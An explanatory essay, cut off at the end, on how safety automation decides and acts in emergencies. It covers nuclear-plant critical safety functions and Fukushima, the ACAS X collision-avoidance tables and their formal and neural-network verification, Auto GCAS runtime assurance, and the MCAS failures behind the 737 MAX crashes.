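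Three Mile Island had a different make of reactor, but its accident shows how the core cooling tree helps. If the pressure falls to 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F, so thermocouples that read 545°F indicate no subcooling, whatever the pressurizer level. The tree then ends in yellow at best, and Farley's guidance is to keep the emergency water flowing. The pressurizer level, which misled the operators in 1979, appears only in the lowest-ranked tree.

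Some limits took more work to make independent of the cause. For example, a thick steel vessel can crack if it cools too fast under pressure, and the cooling rate varies from one accident to another. Farley's analysts assumed that the water temperature drops from 550°F instantly, which is worse than any real cooling rate. They could then draw a single curve of safe pressures and temperatures that covers every accident. As a result, some crews will get a red warning when the vessel is in no danger.

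### What the method takes for granted

The procedures work only if the instruments are at least roughly accurate. Farley's designers allowed for some errors. The core cooling tree turns red only when at least five thermocouples read above 1,200°F, since a few might fail and read too high. The designers also set stricter limits for bad conditions inside the containment building. In those conditions, the required subcooling rose from 23 degrees to 189 in one of Farley's reactors and 223 in the other, although the plant expected to bring both down to about 78. These allowances don't help if the instruments stop working altogether.

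The list of functions also has to be complete. Plants name and divide the functions differently. The Salem plant's *Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, for example, has a tree for "thermal shock" where Farley has one for integrity. The Farley document treats such differences as mostly semantic and completeness as the real issue. Its list covers only a reactor that is meant to be shut down. Plants also keep used fuel in pools of water that need cooling, and none of the six trees covers these pools.

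Finally, the procedures work only if the crew can carry them out. A status tree can identify the right procedure even when every pump that procedure needs is flooded. The procedures can also conflict. For example, releasing steam quickly to cool the core may chill the vessel enough to threaten its integrity. Core cooling ranks higher, but the crew still has to accept the risk to the vessel.

### Fukushima

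The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 challenged all of these assumptions. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the three operating reactors shut down as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and disabled the battery supply at Units 1 and 2. The control room for those two units lost its lights and nearly all its readings. These were boiling-water reactors with different procedures from Farley's, but their operators needed readings and working equipment just as much.

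The operators gathered car batteries to power individual instruments. The Unit 1 gauge then showed water above the top of the fuel, but it was wrong, and the core was already uncovered. The operators knew they had to get water into the reactors and relieve the pressure in the containments. However, fire engines could not pump water in until the reactor pressure was low, and opening the valves to lower it took power that the operators did not have. Workers sent to open a containment vent by hand had to turn back because of the radiation. All three cores melted. For days, officials also feared that a fuel pool at Unit 4 had run dry, although it had not.

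Outside help was disrupted too. An interviewee in *Krisenmanagement in Kerntechnischen Notfällen* (2025) says that the off-site emergency centre in Okuma, close to the plant, had to evacuate to Fukushima city, which left the people managing the response without its monitoring systems.

The scheme of functions still gave the right priorities at Fukushima, but the crew had lost the means to act on them. In response, the NRC ordered every US plant in 2012 to prepare for losing all its alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water at the same time, whatever the cause. Plant owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where floods and earthquakes should not destroy them, and added connection points for the hoses and cables. The industry keeps more equipment at two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. This extends the symptom-based idea to hardware, because the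 planners specified the condition of the plant without specifying which disaster would cause it.

*Severe-accident guidance* applies once core damage has begun. It shifts the priority from saving the fuel to protecting the containment, and it gives a technical support team options to weigh instead of fixed steps. US plants had adopted it before Fukushima. The NRC made the portable-equipment measures a permanent requirement in 2019 but left the guidance voluntary.

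### Software that follows the procedures

A computer can easily follow a status tree, and 1980s systems could already display one on a colour screen with live readings. Carrying out the procedure at the end of the tree is harder. *AutoGraph* (2025), a framework for automating procedures in digital control rooms, attributes part of the difficulty to existing computer-based procedures, which handle complicated conditions poorly and in many cases suit human readers better than machines.

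*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a software agent that helps operators work through procedures. Its example of a shutdown is a list of mouse clicks at particular screen coordinates that lower the operator's power setting from 50 to 49 to 48. This is routine automation, because somebody knew all the steps beforehand.

Research on emergencies has often returned to event-based methods. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) uses language-model agents to support emergency decisions in a simplified plant simulation, built with a library for making video games. *NRT-Bench* (2026) is closer to Farley's scheme. Its simulated control room has language models as operators and recalculates six critical safety functions at every step, although it is meant to test whether attackers can manipulate the models. Its plant is abstracted from public regulatory documents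 and uses no data from a real plant. Success in either simulator would be only weak evidence that the software could handle a real accident.

*GURU* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement for small reactors with no crew on site and an unreliable link to their human supervisor. Fast approximate models may help operate the reactors, but they have no authority over safety decisions, which are based on validated physics.

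### What US regulators accept

The NRC has so far allowed for reactors without operators mainly by asking for designs that do not need them. On 25 March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. It is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

Part 53 creates a class of plant called a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*, which the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) defines by five criteria. Broadly, the plant must meet its safety limits in an accident without relying on human action. Its safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and no credible human error may disable them. The operators at Three Mile Island made this kind of error when they cut back the emergency water. A design can comply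 through inherent characteristics, such as fuel that cools itself without pumps, so it may not need clever software.

These criteria cover only the events that the applicant has analysed, and that list may again be incomplete. A plant could meet the criteria and still need help in an event that nobody considered. At Fukushima, there were people on site who could look for car batteries, but a plant designed to need no help might have nobody there to improvise.

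A second framework would go further for the smallest reactors. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, proposes a new Part 57. A presidential order set 23 November as the deadline for the final rule. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* explains that applicants could include designs and programmes for remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC was still seeking comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

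Power Magazine also reports that applicants could analyse a single worst-case accident instead of a wide range of events. This resembles the instant temperature drop in Farley's vessel calculation, and it avoids the problem of an incomplete list as long as the chosen accident really is the worst. There is still little experience to check such judgements against. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* that no small modular reactor was operating commercially in the United States in mid-November 2026.

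## Manoeuvres calculated in advance: ACAS X and Auto GCAS

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before they would meet and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed this advice, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what the equipment had advised and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

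Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it, but the rules of the time did not make clear which took precedence. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly by designers of the newest such system, explains that pilots must now put the equipment's advice above a controller's instruction. Controllers must stop trying to separate an aircraft from others once they learn that it is responding to such advice. This ranking makes sense even though the controller may sometimes have the better plan, because the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates its advice by radio and the controller has no part in that exchange.

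The rule helps only if pilots follow it. Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds* describes a Eurocontrol review of 1,184 alerts over 12 months, in which only 38% of pilots responded correctly. Many errors may have been harmless, but a designer can't assume that the pilot will do exactly what the equipment advises.

### Replacing the rules with a table

The aircraft at Überlingen carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is still mandatory on large airliners. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft as straight lines. If they would pass too close, it calculates how much separation a climb and a descent would each give, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and selects the direction that gives more. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues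 cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

This simple logic needs many extra rules to cope with poor sensor data, awkward geometries and pilots who don't act as expected. The rules interact, so engineers find it hard to predict what a small change will do. As air traffic increased, TCAS also produced more unnecessary alerts.

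Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US standards body RTCA accepted on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Its designers did not write rules for choosing a manoeuvre. They described the problem mathematically and had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation beforehand. The description is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and it has four parts:

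- The states are the situations that can arise. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally.
- The actions are the available pieces of advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet a minute", plus saying nothing.
- The motion model gives the probability of each next state. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
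- The costs are large for a collision and small for issuing advice, strengthening it or reversing it.

The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ time steps left, if every later choice is the best available. It is the immediate cost of the action plus the average cost of what follows:

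$$Q_k(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s'), \qquad V_k(s) = \min_{a} Q_k(s,a).$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $V_0(s)$ is the cost of a collision if $s$ is a collision state and zero otherwise. The computer starts with $V_0$ and uses *dynamic programming* to calculate every $Q_1$, then every $Q_2$, and so on.

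A toy version fits on a page. Suppose that heights come in steps of 100 feet, and a collision means that the aircraft are level when they pass. Without advice, the height difference stays the same with probability ½ in each step and moves 100 feet up or down with probability ¼ each. Advice to climb adds 100 feet to whatever would have happened. A collision costs 1,000, and each step of advice costs 20. For an aircraft level with the other one or above it, the expected costs are:

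| Height above the other aircraft | One step left, no advice | One step left, climb | Two steps left, no advice | Two steps left, climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 500 | 270 | 145 | 97.5 |
| 100 ft | 250 | 20 | 77.5 | 25 |
| 200 ft | 0 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

In the second row, the aircraft are 100 feet apart with two steps left. Without advice, there is a ¼ chance that they become level, where the best remaining choice has a cost of 270, and a ½ chance that they stay 100 feet apart, where it has a cost of 20. The expected cost is therefore 67.5 + 10 = 77.5. Advice to climb has an immediate cost of 20 and a ¼ chance of being needed again, for an expected cost of 25, so the table entry would be a climb. At 200 feet, waiting has the lower expected cost.

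If we raise the penalty for advice from 20 to 100 and solve the table again, the best choice when the aircraft are level with two steps left is now to wait. Waiting has an expected penalty of 225, and climbing has one of 237.5. The chance of a collision from that state doubles, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. The rule that level aircraft should wait follows from the decision to treat an alert as a tenth as bad as a collision instead of a fiftieth, although nobody wrote that rule explicitly.

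The motion model matters just as much. If aircraft never drifted from their paths, a pair 100 feet apart would be safe in this example and the table would never advise a climb. Reviewing ACAS X therefore means examining its costs and probabilities, and a reader can't easily see from these what the system will do. This makes it harder to review than TCAS, whose rules one could in principle read and object to individually.

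Katz and colleagues plot a simplified policy that waits in the same way. If the two aircraft are nearly level and still some way apart, it is often better to hold off until it is clear which will end up higher. The policy also gives no advice in a region just before impact, where neither a climb nor a descent would prevent the collision and an alert would only add a penalty. A pilot might prefer to try something anyway, but giving no advice is optimal under the penalties assigned.

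Choosing the real costs took a 15-month cycle of simulation and adjustment, a form of validation that no proof can replace. The result had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. The random motion in the simulated encounters came from nine months of radar tracks over the United States.

In flight, the sensors can't determine the exact state, so the equipment averages the table's costs over the likely states and picks the action with the lowest average. It repeats this every second. If a crew does the opposite of what the equipment advised, as the Tupolev crew did, the next lookup starts from the new situation and can reverse the advice.

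When there are several intruders, ACAS X scores each action against each intruder separately and chooses the action whose worst score is least bad. Each combination of intruders could otherwise require its own table, so this method is practical, but it is not optimal. In one of Katz and colleagues' examples, two intruders are equally close, one on each side, so both turns look equally bad and the system does nothing.

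### Checking 648 billion table entries

No one can prove that ACAS X always prevents a collision, since two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead asked whether the table ever gives unsafe advice when safe advice is available. They worked with the developers on run 13, a version that came several years before the final standard. They used "collision" to mean the industry's *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

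They first worked out a *safe region* for each piece of advice: all the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will stay clear of the intruder. For example, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute pulls up with at least a quarter of a g until reaching that rate and then holds it. The slowest permitted response traces a parabola followed by a straight line. The pilot's aircraft is safe from an intruder that stays more than 100 feet below this path, because any stronger response takes the aircraft higher.

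They then proved that the regions are correct using KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers every trajectory a compliant pilot could fly. Finally, they compared the regions with the table's advice at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points.

Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to respond, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice passed the check or no advice would have. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed but different advice would have passed.

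In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. Another is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate, and they will pass in about 22 seconds. If both maintain their rates, they reach the same height after 12 seconds and are roughly 1,000 feet apart when they pass. The table advised the climbing aircraft "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 150 feet, while the other aircraft descends about 1,100, and they pass with 67 feet between them. The developers traced the fault largely to a poor estimate of horizontal timing and began improving it.

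Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, but the proof assumed that the pilot would keep following the first advice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues therefore also counted advice as safe if the system could still correct it in time. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would respond. In one that remained, both aircraft are descending 300 feet apart, and the table advises continuing down because that looks less risky. Even the strongest descent available would not get the aircraft clear, but an early climb would have.

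The 2015 percentage also makes the results look a little better than they were. According to the 2016 paper, the original kind of check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where no advice was yet in force. There were still about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

The proof simplifies real flight by assuming that the intruder flies in a straight line and that the sensors are perfect. The comparison also covers only grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the scores from neighbouring points, and the blend can favour an action that was not the best at any of those points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too. Simulation remains useful, and the ACAS X team had independently found the "do not climb" problem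 that way. The proof was particularly valuable because it turned a question about infinitely many future paths into a formula that a computer could evaluate 648 billion times.

### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Its table is so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. The networks only approximate the table, so checking the table's entries no longer shows what the drone will do.

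*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to prove properties of such networks. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which neurons had positive totals, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But with 300 neurons, there are $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible combinations to check.

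The Reluplex method avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image processing, explains that the solver lets some neurons' inputs and outputs disagree temporarily and repairs them as it goes. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs are not enough. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the rule, no such input exists, even among those nobody thought to test.

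The rules for ACAS Xu were ten properties, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, advise a turn". Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. These problems are now a standard test for verification software, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each.

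However, none of the ten properties rules out a collision. Each concerns a single output of a network, whereas a collision depends on a minute or two of flight in which the networks issue new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of advice and flight. They assumed the easiest conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and a drone that turned immediately and exactly as advised.

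They started from possible collisions and worked backwards. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and latest advice, and rounded the networks' inputs so that the number of cases to check was finite. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the cases in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until either no cases remained or they reached an encounter that began outside the system's range of ten nautical miles. The second outcome meant they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

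This usually took less than a minute. When they replayed the paths on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one collision, a faster aircraft was behind the drone, which was already moving out of the way when the networks turned it back into the other aircraft's path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before impact, probably because the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to +180 degrees.

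They proved a version with rounded inputs safe for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But they found another collision in the original networks at 964 feet per second. Ordinary simulation would be unlikely to reveal it. Only about seven of 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically ended in a collision, and none of those collisions involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second.

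The networks compressed an early prototype, so these results don't show how ACAS X performs in service. Some of the collisions also involve a drone too slow for any late turn to save it, which is more a limit of the system's range than a mistake by the networks. The backward turn is harder to excuse. It also shows that a correct proof may not rule out collisions, because a system could satisfy all ten properties, reasonable as they were, and still cause one.

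*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network breaks a rule, which is more informative than a "no" when violations happen only sometimes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table itself instead of replacing it with networks. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a branching series of yes-or-no tests. It can reproduce every entry exactly, in which case earlier checks of the table would still apply. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) keeps the networks but puts a safety net around them to make certification possible.

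The advice is also hard to explain afterwards. With the table, investigators can look up the scores and see that the chosen action had the lowest expected cost, although that is not much of an explanation. Even that is harder with a network. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules that lead to each piece of ACAS Xu advice, but it writes them in terms of neuron values in a middle layer, so they may help an engineer more than a pilot or a court.

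All of this work also assumes that the system is meant to handle the encounter. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near the ground on the approach to Washington, D.C., in the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS performed as intended, but it does not issue manoeuvre advice at such low heights. They see the accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

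### Auto GCAS

ACAS X advises airline pilots, who may respond late, wrongly or not at all. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) instead takes over the controls to prevent fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. This can happen when a pilot is concentrating on a target, loses track of which way is up, or blacks out in a hard turn and cannot respond to a warning. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

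The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

It may seem odd to put the system's whole purpose last. But fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that grabbed the controls during an attack run could get them killed. They would also switch it off, and then it would save nobody. So if the system has reason to doubt its own data, it should do nothing, even though this will occasionally mean missing a real emergency. (Boeing's MCAS, which pushed an airliner's nose down because of one faulty sensor, had no such priority.)

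Auto GCAS uses a simple recovery manoeuvre, which *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre. It is designed to do this only after a pilot would have pulled up.

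A rough calculation shows how the second requirement and the third can both be met. Suppose that a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 800 feet per second, with its wings level. Of the 5 g pull, gravity takes up about 1 g, which leaves 4 g, or about 129 feet per second squared, to bend the flight path upwards. The path is an arc of radius

$$R = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{800^2}{129} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ feet},$$

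and the aircraft loses $R(1 - \cos 30^\circ)$, or about 660 feet, before it is level. A pilot who prefers to pull 3 g needs about 1,330 feet. Between those two heights, Auto GCAS can safely wait to see whether the pilot is going to act. If the aircraft is upside down and needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 400 feet, so the system has to start earlier. A real system would also add a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

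By the end of testing in 2010, engineers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative, this supports a failure rate below about 0.2% per recovery with 95% confidence, which is impressive for flight tests. The tests are weaker evidence for the first requirement, because the harm to rule out there is an unwanted recovery during ordinary flying, which could happen in any hour that the fleet spends in the air.

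The US Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory has counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved. That count is a few years old, so the total is probably higher now, but it already exceeds the ten lives that DefenceTalk quoted as the forecast for the F-16's remaining service. One save came during air-to-air training in Arizona, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The accidents Auto GCAS prevents are easier to count than those prevented by most safety systems, because it acts so late that little time remains for anything else to save the aircraft. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

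### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is a standard example of runtime assurance, and the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses it throughout. The pilot is the untrusted main controller, whom nobody can formally verify, and the roll and pull-up is the fallback.

The monitor's condition for switching to the fallback is harder to get right than it looks. It is not enough to check that nothing bad has happened yet. A fighter in the dive described above is undamaged at 500 feet, but it needs 660 feet to pull out, so it is already lost. The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside the set of states from which the fallback still works:

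$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, x : \text{the fallback, started in state } x, \text{ avoids harm from then on} \,\}.$$

At each check, the monitor tests whether every state that the main controller could reach before the next check is in $\mathcal{R}$. If so, the main controller stays in control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system is still in $\mathcal{R}$. By induction over the checks, a system that starts in $\mathcal{R}$ stays safe whatever the main controller does. The only fact about the main controller that this proof uses is how far it can move the system between checks.

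Engineers can compute $\mathcal{R}$ in advance and store it, or have the monitor simulate the fallback at every check, as Auto GCAS does. The monitor can also change the main controller's commands by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, instead of handing over completely to the fallback. This interferes less, but it makes behaviour near the limit harder to predict than it would be with a single fixed manoeuvre.

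Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for ACAS X, in which a monitor would check the table's advice against the proven safe regions and substitute safe advice where necessary. The table could then balance safety against nuisance alerts without anyone proving all 648 billion entries correct. Engineers now put monitors around learned planners in cars and robots for a similar reason.

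The guarantee depends on the fallback working and on the accuracy of the model used to calculate $\mathcal{R}$. A terrain map may lack a newly built mast, and an aircraft with a damaged wing may not manage 5 g. Two fallbacks can also conflict, for example if the way to avoid the ground leads into another aircraft. The Air Force's answer is a combined system, which Weber describes as the first fully automatic one to cover both dangers. However, its designers had to anticipate that conflict, and a monitor that covers only terrain and traffic will not respond to an engine fire.

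## Acting on an inferred emergency: MCAS and Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS does nothing when its data may be unreliable, but Boeing's MCAS and Garmin's Autoland take control on weaker evidence. MCAS pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX when a sensor reading suggested that the aircraft was close to a stall. Autoland flies and lands a small aircraft when there are signs that the pilot no longer can. Both have acted on a wrong inference. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, while Autoland safely landed an aircraft near Denver with two conscious pilots on board.

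### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow, so a pilot approaching a stall could pull back too easily. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the design still had to comply.

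Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, says that MCAS made the aircraft handle so much like older 737s that pilots of those models would need no simulator training.

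Pilots can move the same stabilizer with switches on the control wheel. This is called *trimming*, and it saves them from constantly pulling or pushing on the column. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees per activation. Flight tests showed this was not enough at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the direction MCAS pushed it, so two uncorrected activations could move it to the end of its range.

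The higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. KNKT gives a rate of 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. The time to reach each limit is therefore

$$\frac{0.6}{0.27} \approx 2.2 \text{ seconds}, \qquad \frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ seconds.}$$

The original version of MCAS would have stopped moving the stabilizer before most pilots could respond, so a slow pilot would have been no worse off than a quick one. With the new limit, a pilot who intervened after three seconds had to correct only about a third as much movement as one who let it finish.

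### A hazard rating that relied on the pilots

Boeing had to rate the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation and chose "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, which a single sensor could meet. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in ten million hours, and meeting it generally takes two sensors. The lower rating also spared Boeing a more rigorous analysis that could have identified the single sensor as a weak point.

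The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would deal with the problem. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the main assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance: pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, promptly trim away the extra force on the column, and follow any memorised procedure. KNKT puts the assumed response time at three seconds, and House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) put it at four. The difference is probably the second that some FAA guidance adds for noticing that something is wrong.

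Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and messages about conflicting speeds and altitudes. KNKT found that the tests also omitted the full 2.5-degree movement and repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew to trim out each one.

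One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic", according to the House Democrats. CBS News reports that six internal documents recorded this result, but Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines. The company has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

KNKT also estimated that the sensors fail about once per million hours of use, based on one failure in a 737 MAX fleet that had flown roughly 500,000 hours by the first crash, with two sensors per aircraft. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. One failure is a poor basis for a rate, though. Over a longer record, Boeing counted 25 stall-warning activations, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, in 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in ten million. At that rate, a single sensor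 might just have met the limit for a hazardous failure. It would still have been about a hundred times too unreliable for a failure that can destroy the aircraft, for which the traditional limit is one in a billion hours. The main mistake was therefore probably in judging the consequences of a sensor failure rather than its likelihood.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. An earlier repair had left the replacement miscalibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On that night's flight to Jakarta, the control column began to shake as soon as the aircraft left the ground, warning of a stall. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving and helped the crew. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, a pair of cutout switches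 that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. They trimmed with a hand-operated wheel for the rest of the flight. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the conflicting speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning or the switches.

A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610. The same warnings appeared at once, and when the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS. The crew later retracted them without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

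MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it with bursts of trim that mostly lasted three to seven seconds. Meanwhile, the first officer could not find the unreliable airspeed checklist at first, then found it and read it aloud. That checklist does not call for using the cutout switches.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's bursts of trim were shorter, between one and four seconds, and the nose-down trim built up. By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory maximum of 75. He exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. The recording ended exactly a minute after the first officer confirmed that he had control, and all 189 people on board died.

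The captain pulled on the column less than two seconds after the first activation, as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But he did not start trimming until the activation had finished, and neither pilot ever identified the cause.

The behaviour of MCAS made it hard to recognise. The cutout switches are part of the procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer, which moves continuously, but this one stopped whenever the captain trimmed. His trimming also reset MCAS. If he had not trimmed, it would have activated only once, although he would have had to hold the nose up by force. The shaking column may have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew could not look up MCAS in the operating manual because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed. Boeing considered it an automatic function that worked in the background and did not need a new procedure.

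After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the symptoms of a sensor fault to the flight manual and to emphasise the cutout switches. This did not prevent the second crash. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 59 degrees above that from the right. Preliminary data indicate that the crew used the switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they found that they could not trim it by hand. About half a minute before impact, they appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

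### A faithful implementation of a bad specification

The flight recorder from Flight 610 shows MCAS repeatedly doing what Boeing had specified. It moved the stabilizer because the angle-of-attack reading was high, the flaps were retracted and a pilot was flying by hand, and it reset when the pilot trimmed. A check of the code against these requirements would have found no fault. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, as saying of the certification that "it was compliant and people died". The fault was in the requirements, which treated one sensor's reading as the aircraft's true angle of attack and left the pilots to deal with any error.

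Boeing had not updated its stabilizer safety assessment for the 2.5-degree limit, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change, according to KNKT. One piece of display software failed to meet its specification. A message that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Without this message, the Lion Air pilots and the engineers had more trouble finding the fault.

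The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response, and drew a comparison with Air France 447. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might set off, to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require cockpit tools that identify the most urgent action. It was also worried that the FAA was still certifying other aircraft the same way. These crews had a harder job in one respect than the operators Bainbridge described, because the automation was still moving the controls while they tried to understand it.

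### The redesign

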